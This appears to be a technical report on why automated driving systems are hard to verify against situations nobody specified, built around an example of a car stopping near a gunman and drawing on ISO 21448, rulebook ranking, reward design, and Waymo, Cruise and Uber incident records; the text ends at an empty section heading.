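# Verifying learned driving behaviour against situations nobody specified

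## What does it mean to verify a driving system against a case nobody specified?

In automated driving, software steers, brakes and watches the road in place of a human driver. Before a company sends out a car with nobody at the wheel, it needs reason to believe that the car will behave acceptably. The established method is to write down what the system must do, then check that it does it. This is hard to apply on public roads because much of a modern automated car's behaviour comes from neural networks, which engineers train on data rather than program line by line, and because traffic keeps producing situations that nobody wrote down.

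A car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) on a two-lane street. Another car has stopped 40 m ahead in the same lane, and an armed person stands half hidden behind it. The oncoming lane, across a solid centre line, is empty. This is the report's standing example.

At constant speed the car reaches the obstacle in three seconds. It can easily avoid a collision, because a steady deceleration of about 2.2 m/s², much gentler than an emergency stop, brings it to rest within the 40 m. But a smooth stop behind the obstacle, which would normally be good driving, leaves the passengers a few metres from the weapon. A human driver might notice people running, part of a rifle above the bonnet, or a crouch that doesn't fit someone changing a tyre. The driver might then swerve over the solid line and accelerate away, or brake hard and reverse.

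The example is a thought experiment with no known published origin. The most similar case is on a slide from an introductory computing course at the University of Illinois, in *ECE 101 Lecture 23* (Lumetta and Roy Choudhury, 2022). Lumetta and Roy Choudhury ask how much danger a car must be in before it deliberately runs someone down, give the example of a human pointing an automatic rifle at the car, and leave the answer to society. Milder versions do happen. TechSpot reports that a man showed what looked like a knife to a rider in a driverless Waymo taxi waiting at a red light.

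### How an automated car drives

The traditional design divides the work into four jobs. Perception turns the output of cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands.

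In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that separate modules are attractive in practice because each has a clear technical objective and engineers can see fairly well where it goes wrong. The weak points are the interfaces between modules, because a sensing module passes on only the kinds of fact its designers made room for. In the running example, the planner might receive an accurate report of a stationary pedestrian, partly occluded, 41 m ahead, with no mention of the rifle.

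End-to-end designs try to remove this bottleneck. Engineers train one network, or several coupled networks, to turn sensor input into a planned path, and they adjust the whole system together to improve the final driving. The term "end-to-end" has broadened over the years. Many current systems still build an internal map or a set of object descriptions, as Guan and colleagues point out, but they count as end-to-end because training also adjusts those internal parts to improve the driving. A learned driving policy is a network trained in this way to produce a path from sensor input or a description of the scene.

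Such a policy learns mostly by imitation. Engineers adjust it until its output resembles recordings of human driving. The known weakness is that a small error carries the car into a position that the recordings rarely contain, where the next error tends to be larger, and so on until the car leaves its route or hits something. To counter this, the training data for ChauffeurNet, an early imitation-trained driver, included artificially disturbed situations so that the network also saw recoveries. In reinforcement learning, the other main method, the policy drives in a simulator, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Guan and colleagues regard it as most useful alongside imitation, for interacting with other traffic and recovering from the policy's own mistakes.

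Neither method by itself covers the standing example of fleeing a gunman. Recordings of human driving contain hardly any cases of it, and a simulator includes it only if somebody added a gunman and thought to reward escape.

### Checking against a specification, and checking the specification

A specification states what the system must and must not do, precisely enough to check. Verification checks whether the system meets the specification, while validation checks whether the specification is right for the real world. Suppose the specification requires the car to stop at least 5 m short of any stationary obstacle in its lane. In the standing example, the car does this and passes verification, but the specification itself is at fault, which only validation could find.

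Taken literally, nobody can verify a car against a case its specification doesn't cover, because there is nothing to compare the behaviour with. People who ask for such verification usually want one of two other things. They may want a requirement broad enough to cover the case without naming it, for instance that the car must not carry its passengers closer to someone who threatens them. The difficulty is then to define "threatens" precisely enough to check. Or they may want evidence that good behaviour in the tested cases carries over to the untested ones. That inference about how the system generalises can be strong or weak, but it doesn't settle what the car will do in a particular untested case, such as 40 m from a rifle.

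The main standard on this subject, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), uses "verification" and "validation" a little differently. It deals with cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken. In the standard, validation means assurance, from examination and tests, that the car will meet its acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence. One criterion might be a maximum number of incidents per hour. *Driving safety forward*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that verification tests weaknesses engineers have already identified, under the conditions that trigger them, whereas validation covers the operating environment widely enough to discover conditions nobody had identified. The term "driving policy" also has two meanings. ISO defines it as the strategy and rules that make an action acceptable, while machine-learning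 researchers use it for the network that drives.

Every such system also has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive itself. The running example falls well within a normal urban ODD. A developer could try to exclude armed people from the ODD, but the car could still encounter them. Unlike an aircraft, which relies on a human pilot to keep it out of weather it can't handle, a driverless car has to enforce its own limits. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that the car also needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside those limits.

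The standard example of a case nobody specified is an edge case, a rare situation that the system must handle and that its designers may not have foreseen. The term has no single definition in the literature. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) collects several, including an older one of Koopman's under which an edge case stops being one once engineers have identified and handled it. Other researchers reserve the term for an extreme value of a single parameter and call an unusual combination of normal values a corner case.

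More recently, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* has tied the term "edge case" to the training data. Anything under-represented there is an edge case for the car, however common people find it. Koopman describes the difficult ones as new combinations of ordinary things. If a person is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, wait and then go. If a road worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the sign turns. Any decent training set includes people, poles and signs, but the two situations differ in how these relate to each other.

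The running example is mostly of this type. Stopped cars, half-visible people and solid lines are common, and the rifle, if the sensors detect it at all, is a small dark shape that changes what the rest of the scene means. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-car company May Mobility, made a similar distinction in comments to Tech Brew. He said that general vision software copes fairly well with strange-looking objects, such as a disco ball carried down the street, but that situations requiring reasoning about human behaviour are trickier.

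### The four areas of ISO 21448

A scenario is a described course of events on the road. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, based on whether the developers know about them and whether they lead the car to behave hazardously.

| | Does not cause hazardous behaviour | Causes hazardous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown to the developers | Area 4 | Area 3 |

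Work under the standard aims to shrink the two hazardous areas. For Area 2, developers evaluate the risk of each known scenario and change the system until it is acceptable. The scenarios in Area 3 are unknown, so the case for it has to be based on statistical testing, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), of Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. They also caution that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not how likely or harmful they are. A developer can therefore move thousands of scenarios from unknown to known and hardly reduce the risk if the deadly ones remain unknown.

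The standing example seems to belong in Area 3, unknown and hazardous, at least until somebody thinks of it. The difficulty is that ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's own hazardous behaviour. That definition was plainly written with crashes in mind, and the harm here comes from the gunman. On a strict reading, the car has behaved correctly, so the example falls into Area 4 and the developer has nothing to fix. But one can argue that stopping within a few metres of the weapon is itself hazardous behaviour, which puts the example in Area 3. This reading seems better, since a passenger would hardly accept that the choice of where to stop had nothing to do with the danger.

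Once somebody describes the example, it also moves from the unknown scenarios to the known ones. A developer can then build the scene in a simulator and tune the car until it escapes. But only one arrangement of cars and people, at one distance, has become known. An attacker on a motorcycle, or a gunman standing in the oncoming lane, may be as unknown as before. So a pass on the standing example is weak evidence about unspecified cases in general, and it becomes weaker the more the developer has practised on that example.

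The standard provides no way to measure how much is left in Area 3. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but no method or metric for the size of the hazardous set, according to the literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). (SOTIF is the standard's abbreviation for safety of the intended functionality.) Koopman and Widen point out that the standard acknowledges gaps in specifications, yet still relies on the assumption that developers can make specifications complete enough before the car goes on sale.

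### Four ways to fail

Suppose an automated car meets the standing example, brakes smoothly and stops behind the obstacle. Any of four different failures inside the car could look like this from the pavement, and recording only where the car stopped doesn't distinguish them. The standard's vocabulary helps a little. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) locates weaknesses in the parts of the system that sense, plan or act, and separates gaps in the specification from limits of technical performance.

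**The weapon is not seen.** This is mainly a performance limit. A camera with 3,840 pixels across 120 degrees covers about 0.03 degrees per pixel, so a rifle barrel 2 cm thick at 40 m appears about one pixel wide, if the stopped car doesn't hide it. Engineers can expose this failure without any driving by showing the system images or staged scenes with weapons at various distances and degrees of concealment, then counting the misses. This works only if the system reports weapons. If an end-to-end network outputs only a path, engineers have to probe its internal activity or infer from the path what it detected.

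**The car detects the threat but does not recognise it as one.** Driving software sorts the world into a few abstract categories, and every human-shaped blob becomes a pedestrian, as researchers who study videos of self-driving cars write in The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*. A car can pass a sensing test by detecting both the person and the object, yet still not recognise the threat. Paired scenes test this better. Engineers run the same street scene twice, changing only whether the object is a rifle or an umbrella, or whether bystanders flee or stroll, and compare what the car does. The comparison also guards against a false pass. Cars routinely pull out around stopped vehicles, so a car that crosses the line and drives off may have treated the scene as double parking. If it does the same for the umbrella, it has not shown that it recognises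 the threat.

**The planner may recognise a threat but have no reason to avoid it.** Suppose a person is threatening the car, and its planner scores each possible path for collision risk, discomfort, broken traffic rules and delay. Stopping adds a little delay, swerving across the line breaks a rule, and reversing adds discomfort and some risk from behind. If the score doesn't include danger from a person, the planner will choose to stop, however good the sensing. A robotics researcher describes a harmless example in Scientific American, in which a small automated shuttle in Las Vegas detected a truck reversing towards it, stopped, and stayed there until the truck grazed its bumper. To isolate the fault, engineers can bypass the sensors in simulation and give the planner a perfect description of the scene, including the threat. If it still stops, better cameras won't help. The test also needs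 a pass criterion, so somebody must first judge whether swerving, reversing or stopping is acceptable.

**Another rule can forbid the right response.** The car may rate escape as the best option and still not take it because a separate rule forbids crossing a solid line. Human drivers readily make exceptions. In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes turning out of his garage to find roadworks blocking the only lawful way on. His only legal option was to stop, but he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. Operators' rules can have the same effect as traffic law. During an attack on a Waymo, the company's support line told the passengers that it would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026).

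Some safety proposals put such rules in a separate layer. Manheim's *Proveably safe self driving cars*, for example, suggests that simple, provable code could restrict what an unproven driving network may output. If that code bans crossing a solid line without exception, it will block the escape even though it is working as designed.

Testers can find a block of this kind by changing one rule at a time. They repeat the simulated scene with a broken line in place of the solid one, and if the car now pulls out, the solid line was holding it back. They can also search the written rules for conflicts, meaning situations in which no manoeuvre satisfies every rule. In this example the search finds none, because stopping behind the car in front breaks no rule. A conflict appears only after someone adds a rule about threats.

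## Why can the right response not be written down in advance?

Engineers routinely add missing rules, and with enough thought someone could write one about threats that handles the standing example exactly as described. It is much harder to write rules for everything else that turns up on a road, including the many scenes that look like the example but call for a different response.

### An open world

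Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people want from a system and what its written specification requires. They trace it to three causes. The surroundings are complex and keep changing, so nobody can describe them fully at design time. The system is also complex and hard to predict. Finally, the car takes over decisions that used to rest on a driver's interpretation, ethical judgement and knowledge of the law. This last cause matters most when there is no backup driver, because the specification then has to settle what the car does in every situation, even when it cannot reach a completely safe state.

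Experience on the road fills some of the gaps in the requirements. Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir (2019), in *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads*, treat test driving mainly as a way to discover requirements, such as how to deal with malicious road users. Each discovery should lead to a new requirement, a better simulator or another test. They still expect gaps in all but the simplest operational design domain, because nobody has a record of every combination of circumstances a car could meet, and roads keep changing.

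Mathematical proof has the same problem, because it requires a model of the car, a model of its surroundings and a property to prove. If the model lets other people do anything physically possible, some sequence of their actions always ends in a crash, and the proof fails for every car. If it limits them to normal traffic behaviour, the proof may succeed, but only because the model excludes people such as a gunman. The property can also be hard to state. To prove that the camera software detects pedestrians correctly, engineers would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and nobody knows how. They can avoid this by specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, for instance by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves.

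That workaround also shows that a specification can be complete even when the list of situations isn't, which limits the open-world argument. The rule "Do not hit anything" covers countless situations that nobody has thought of, and it works because the car can measure distance. The standing example therefore depends on whether anyone can define a threat in quantities the car can measure.

### Trying to write the rule

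A first attempt at a rule might define a threat as anyone holding a gun and require the car to keep away from threats. The car would then flee from an armed police officer at a roadblock, which is itself dangerous. A child with a toy rifle, an actor with a replica on a film set and a hunter walking back to a parked car would also trigger the rule, though none of them threatens passing traffic.

Tighter definitions remove some of these errors and introduce another.

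| Person by the road | "Holds something gun-shaped" | "Holds a real gun" | "Points a real gun at the car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunman in the standing example | Right | Right | Wrong until the gunman takes aim |
| Police officer at a roadblock | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Child with a toy gun | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Actor with a replica | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Hunter carrying a rifle | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

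The last definition works for four of the five people but fails for the gunman, the one it was written for, because the car may have used up its three seconds by the time he aims. The definition also relies on the word "real", and at 40 m, where the barrel is about one pixel wide, the car's camera can't resolve the difference between a rifle and a good replica. An officer who does aim at the car probably wants it to stop.

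These five people differ in their intentions. The definition "intends to harm the people in the car" sorts all of them correctly, but a car can't check it because no sensor measures intention. A developer can substitute signs that a car can check, such as a raised weapon or bystanders running, but these give wrong answers, and each needs exceptions. Actors produce all of these signs on purpose, and people also run for a bus. An exception for uniforms gives attackers a reason to wear one, and the definition still doesn't cover knives and petrol bombs.

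Even with a perfect definition of a threat, the rule would conflict with others, since one escape route crosses a solid line. Koopman and colleagues want a machine-readable highway code that includes such exceptions, for example exactly when and how a car may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction. But whoever writes that exception will have a broken-down van in mind. A car that applied it here might drive slowly past the obstruction with its passengers a couple of metres from the gunman.

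The rules on yielding create a worse problem. An armed person who steps into the road is a pedestrian, and the car must give way, so an attacker can hold it there by standing in front of it. Bystanders fleeing across the oncoming lane are also pedestrians, and the car should give way to them. To treat the two differently, the car needs a definition of a threat, which nobody has managed to write.

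People disagree about when a car should break a rule about lane markings, even when there is no gunman. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), several experts would have the car cross a double yellow line to overtake a cyclist, partly because hanging back causes confusion and frustration, though they acknowledge that this may break traffic rules. Dropping the rule altogether would not solve the problem, because a car that ignores lines might well escape the gunman but would sooner or later meet a lorry head-on. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports on a national competition in China in which 20 automated driving systems from leading research institutions drove on real roads among simulated traffic, and 85% of them made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, including crossing double solid yellow lines.

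### Ranking the rules

Human drivers handle such conflicts by treating some rules as more important than others. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the driverless-car company nuTonomy formalised this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule is a function that scores a complete course of events, including what everybody else on the road does. The score is zero for full compliance and higher for worse violations. A speed rule might return the number of seconds the car spent over the limit.

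A rulebook is a set of these rules with a ranking, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which *x* does better.

We can apply this to the running example by adding a rule that counts the seconds the car spends within 15 m of a threatening person. We assume that the gunman stays for 20 seconds and that nothing is following the car.

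| Manoeuvre | Collision | Seconds within 15 m | Crosses solid line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop smoothly 5 m behind the obstacle | None | About 20 | No |
| Swerve past at 13.4 m/s | None | 2.2 | Yes |
| Brake hard, stop 20 m short, reverse | None | 0 | No |

If the developer ranks collisions first, then exposure to the threat, then the line, then comfort, the car brakes at about 4.5 m/s² and reverses. If another car is close behind, reversing risks a collision, so the car swerves instead. Without the exposure rule, the car makes the smooth stop because it is more comfortable. If the developer doesn't rank exposure against the line, the rules don't decide between the stop and the swerve. Censi and colleagues value this freedom because a good specification shouldn't dictate details that nobody cares about. But here it would leave the decisive choice to whoever programs the planner.

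Rulebooks make it possible to compare outcomes even when every option breaks a rule, and a low-ranked rule can't block a manoeuvre that a higher-ranked one requires. In one of Censi's examples, a car going too fast to stop crosses a double solid line rather than hit an obstacle.

But the method can rank only the rules that somebody has written. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalises 19 driving objectives from earlier work and describes them as the most extensive collection to date. None of the 19 concerns hostile people. The clearance rules would keep the car some distance from a gunman, but only because the gunman is a pedestrian it might hit.

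The order of the rules is also unsettled. Nineteen rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, most of them hard to justify. Censi and colleagues regard every priority below human safety as open for discussion, and want public regulation, not engineers, to settle those that affect safety and liability. *DriveCombo* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about traffic rules, uses a published order that begins with pedestrians' lives, omits passengers' lives, and puts emergency exceptions last, below road markings. Taken literally, this order would keep the car behind the solid line.

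Chang and colleagues compared their ranking with people's choices between pairs of paths in 92 scenarios and found that it matched about 81% of the time. Individual raters typically agreed with the group only about 84% of the time, so no fixed ranking had much room to do better. Adjusting the ranking to each scenario raised the match to about 86%. In one scene, several pedestrians came very close to the car. The default ranking favoured steering away, but most raters wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians were responsible for being so close. Holding course is sensible when a crowd is leaving a stadium, but wrong if the people walking up to the car are attackers.

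### How often the rule would be wrong

Censi's rulebooks compare finished outcomes, but the car has to act before it has determined whether the dark shape is a rifle. So the value of a threat rule depends on how often its alarms are correct. The following figures are assumed, to keep the arithmetic easy. A car meets one real armed threat per 10 million miles. Its detector identifies every one, but raises one false alarm per 100,000 miles, over an umbrella or a camera tripod.

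In 50 million miles, a fleet of such cars makes 5 justified swerves and 500 needless ones. Fewer than 1% of the detector's alarms are real, even though it catches every gunman and each car typically goes years between false alarms.

Let *B* be the average harm that a justified swerve prevents and *C* the average harm that a needless one causes. Let *t* and *f* be the rates of real threats and false alarms per mile. The rule does more good than harm only if

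*t* × *B* > *f* × *C*, which means *C*/*B* < *t*/*f*.

With the assumed rates, *t*/*f* is 1/100, so the rule reduces harm only if a needless swerve does less than a hundredth of the harm that a justified one prevents. If fleeing a real gunman lowers expected deaths by 0.05, five justified swerves save 0.25 lives. The rule breaks even if one needless swerve in 2,000 kills somebody, because the 500 needless swerves then cause 0.25 deaths. At one in 1,000, swerving kills twice as many people as it saves. An empty oncoming lane, as in the standing example, might keep the risk below the break-even rate, but a blind bend probably wouldn't.

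The same sum gives a threshold for a single decision. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) tests driving objectives by their indifference points, the probability of success at which a gamble is worth as much as the safe alternative. Compared with stopping, a swerve gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worth making when *p* is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). If *C* is a tenth of *B*, the probability that the threat is real must be above about 9%, but after an alarm in this example it is only 1%. The developer would have to cut false alarms tenfold to reach the threshold.

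The real ratio is probably less favourable. Koopman and colleagues give 327 billion vehicle miles for the UK in 2016. At one armed threat per 10 million miles, that would mean about 32,700 threats that year, which looks far too many. If threats are ten times rarer, the harm from a needless swerve must also be ten times smaller for swerving to be justified. Milder responses need less evidence. Stopping 20 m short instead of 5 m does little harm when nobody is close behind, so it can be justified by weak evidence that would never justify crossing into the oncoming lane.

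*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends ranked rules to choices of this kind. For each rule, the planner calculates how badly each candidate path might violate it, given the ways other people could respond. It reduces that range to one risk figure and ignores any risk below a tolerated level. Developers can base the figure on the average, the worst case or something in between. In the standing example, this choice determines what the car does. With a 1% chance that the threat is real, the average exposure from stopping is 0.2 seconds, which a planner with a half-second tolerance ignores. The worst case is 20 seconds, so a planner using that measure makes the car flee even when the person is only holding an umbrella. The method makes this choice explicit, but someone still has to make it and supply the probabilities,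 including those for how a gunman reacts when the car starts to reverse.

### Demonstrations and rewards are specifications too

Nobody writes rules for a learned driving policy, but someone must still show that its behaviour matches what people intended. Burton and colleagues call this shift from specifying behaviour to verifying it a "no free lunch" effect. In practice, the training data and the reward replace the written specification, and they also have gaps.

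At the assumed rate, 100 million miles of recorded driving would include about ten armed threats. Some of those drivers might have swerved, and others might have reversed or frozen. Nothing in the recordings would indicate which of them chose well.

A reward is closer to a written rule, because somebody has to decide what earns or loses points. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. At least 13 used rewards that favoured habits that usually go with good driving, instead of measuring only the results. Some penalised changing lanes or entering the oncoming lane. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for lane changes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

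Knox and colleagues could also test nine of these rewards on a much more basic comparison, between a car that stays parked and one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven scored the crash higher. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The rewards came from research projects from 2021 or earlier, one of them built around a racing game, so the figures don't describe today's commercial cars, but they show how easily specialists can write down something they don't want. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for checking driving rewards apart from Knox's list of manual checks, parts of which are impractical in a domain this complex.

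Better data and a better reward would still leave the policy's behaviour partly undetermined. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. Their accuracy on the standard test was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A model's score on the standard test gave little indication of how it would do on the altered pictures.

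The experiment used photographs, but the same reasoning applies to driving. Training selects for good performance on the data, and many different networks perform equally well there. Two driving policies could match each other on every recorded street, yet one might reverse away from the gunman while the other pulls up behind the obstacle. The developer could not tell from an ordinary test score which policy the car was using.

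### Judgement that nobody wrote down

Human drivers never learn a rule about gunmen either, yet many would respond sensibly if they met one. The best reply to the argument above is that a learned model might acquire the same kind of judgement without anybody defining a threat, just as networks learned to recognise pedestrians although nobody could define a pedestrian in pixels.

Some newer driving models build on networks trained on huge collections of text and pictures, which include many examples of rifles and fleeing crowds even if the driving data contain none. The AI entrepreneur Steve Shwartz therefore went too far when he argued in The Gradient's *Are Self-Driving Cars Really Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2021) that machines lack common sense and that learning helps only where developers foresaw the situation and supplied examples. Only experiments can show how well such models judge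 an unfamiliar threat.

Deployed cars already make some of the trade-offs that are hard to write down. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo that swerved out of its lane, nearly into oncoming traffic, when a scooter rider fell in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. Outside observers can't tell how much of either manoeuvre came from written priorities and how much from learning. The Tesla example also shows that a car can be flexible about lane lines without judging well when to cross them. A flexible car can also break a clear rule, as Waymo's cars did when they drove past stopped school buses.

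Broad training doesn't remove the variation between models either. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their experiment with a larger network that had first trained on a far bigger set of images. This network was more accurate throughout. The standard deviation between models fell from 2.4 points to 0.8 on pixelated pictures, but rose from 0.8 to 1.9 on low-contrast ones.

A learned policy may well respond correctly to a gunman even though nobody wrote the response down, but a tester still needs a pass criterion to verify that it will. People can supply that criterion by judging each case, since it is often easier to recognise a good response than to state the rule behind it. The legal standard of a careful and competent driver works similarly. But people can judge only cases that someone has staged or that have already happened, and even in ordinary traffic, Chang's raters often disagreed when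 they compared paths.

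## What has happened when driverless cars met situations their rules did not fit?

People can judge a driving decision after it has happened, and the United States has a growing public record of such decisions. A company that finds a safety defect in its cars must send a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. For a driverless car, the recall is usually a software update. Most of the recent reports come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. They are short, and Waymo writes them itself, but they often show which assumption failed.

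### Tempe and San Francisco

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of her movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross in front of the car. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

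Uber rewrote the software, ran the recorded sensor data through it and told investigators that the new version would have recognised Herzberg in time to brake. This was an easy test because the developers already knew what the software had to recognise. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 6 m. Pulling over is one standard way to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable state, usually a stop, that an automated car enters when it cannot or should not continue. The rule to pull over is based on the assumption that moving a short distance to the kerb is harmless.

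Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay still after a collision of that kind. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the driverless service in 2024 before it had restarted, so nobody found out whether the change would have worked in service.

The specification in Tempe left out a whole class of people, while the one in San Francisco covered the situation but prescribed the wrong response.

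### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has swung out its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus, and wait until the bus has finished signalling. Waymo's cars generally stopped, but some set off again too early.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo with nobody at the wheel approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation in October. By then Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

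Waymo gave its explanation in the recall report it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features to stop the cars blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This is useful when a bus is trying to pull out. But when a car was waiting behind or beside a stopped school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car out of the way.

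These features, and the conflict between the two rules, had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The behaviour appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After the change, the software sometimes treated a waiting car as being in a bus's way when it should have stayed put.

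This makes it hard to verify such a system one piece at a time. The law on school buses had not changed, and the recall report mentions no change to the priority-vehicle features. A developer could have tested the new predictor against recorded traffic and found it better on average than the old one. Evidence that the previous release behaved well around school buses still gave little reason to expect the same of the new one, because the behaviour depended on how the parts worked together.

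Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of buses their cars had passed. They updated the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped for it. In terms of the rulebooks described earlier, Waymo corrected the ranking of two rules. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

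The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children board and leave buses, according to an email to Waymo from Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The Robot Report adds that, according to the district, five of the incidents came after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. Because Waymo released the update in stages, some of those cars may still have been running the old version. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

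The best-documented incident after the update happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo was approaching a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an undivided road, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers went past the bus, and the car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. These staff answer driverless cars' questions or suggest a path, usually without steering the car. A fourth human driver passed the bus before an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, followed by a fifth human driver.

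The November correction may have worked here. The car had stopped, identified the one fact that mattered and sent a query about it. The mistake was assuming that a person looking at the scene would be more reliable than the software. NHTSA investigators had raised this point a month earlier, when they asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) what criteria the car or its remote staff used to decide that it could go past a stopped school bus.

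On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the school bus incidents had happened after Waymo said it had finished the software update. Waymo responded that it has received no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

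Without the total number of incidents and their dates, we can't tell whether the update helped just from knowing that most of them came after it, because that period was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before the update was complete, and schools were then in session for roughly 36 weeks before the query opened. If Waymo's cars had kept passing buses at the same weekly rate throughout, about 80% of the incidents would fall after the update. A true share of 55% would mean the weekly rate fell by about 70%, while a share of 90% would mean it more than doubled. These figures assume that NHTSA's count runs right up to the query and includes nothing from before the faulty release.

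Waymo's cars were still passing buses after the company had declared the problem solved. The lack of citations since March does not mean there were no incidents. The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault, on 22 September 2025, produced no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

### Water on the road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Quartz (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the defect is that, on faster roads, the car may slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

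So the sensors worked, and the planner reduced speed, as it should have, but not enough. The failed assumption seems to be that a car should slow down when it is less certain, which is right for most road hazards. But a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control. Slowing down can also be the wrong response in the running example. A car that passed the gunman at half speed would spend about 4.5 seconds within 15 m of him, instead of 2.2.

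On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain but did not change how they assess water. In its May filing, which covered 3,791 vehicles, Waymo called this an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one.

A restriction like this is quick to impose and probably effective against floods that can be predicted from forecasts and maps. It does nothing about a burst water main on a dry day. A taxi company couldn't use a similar restriction for the gunman, because it can't forecast which streets to avoid.

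### Freeway works and closed lanes

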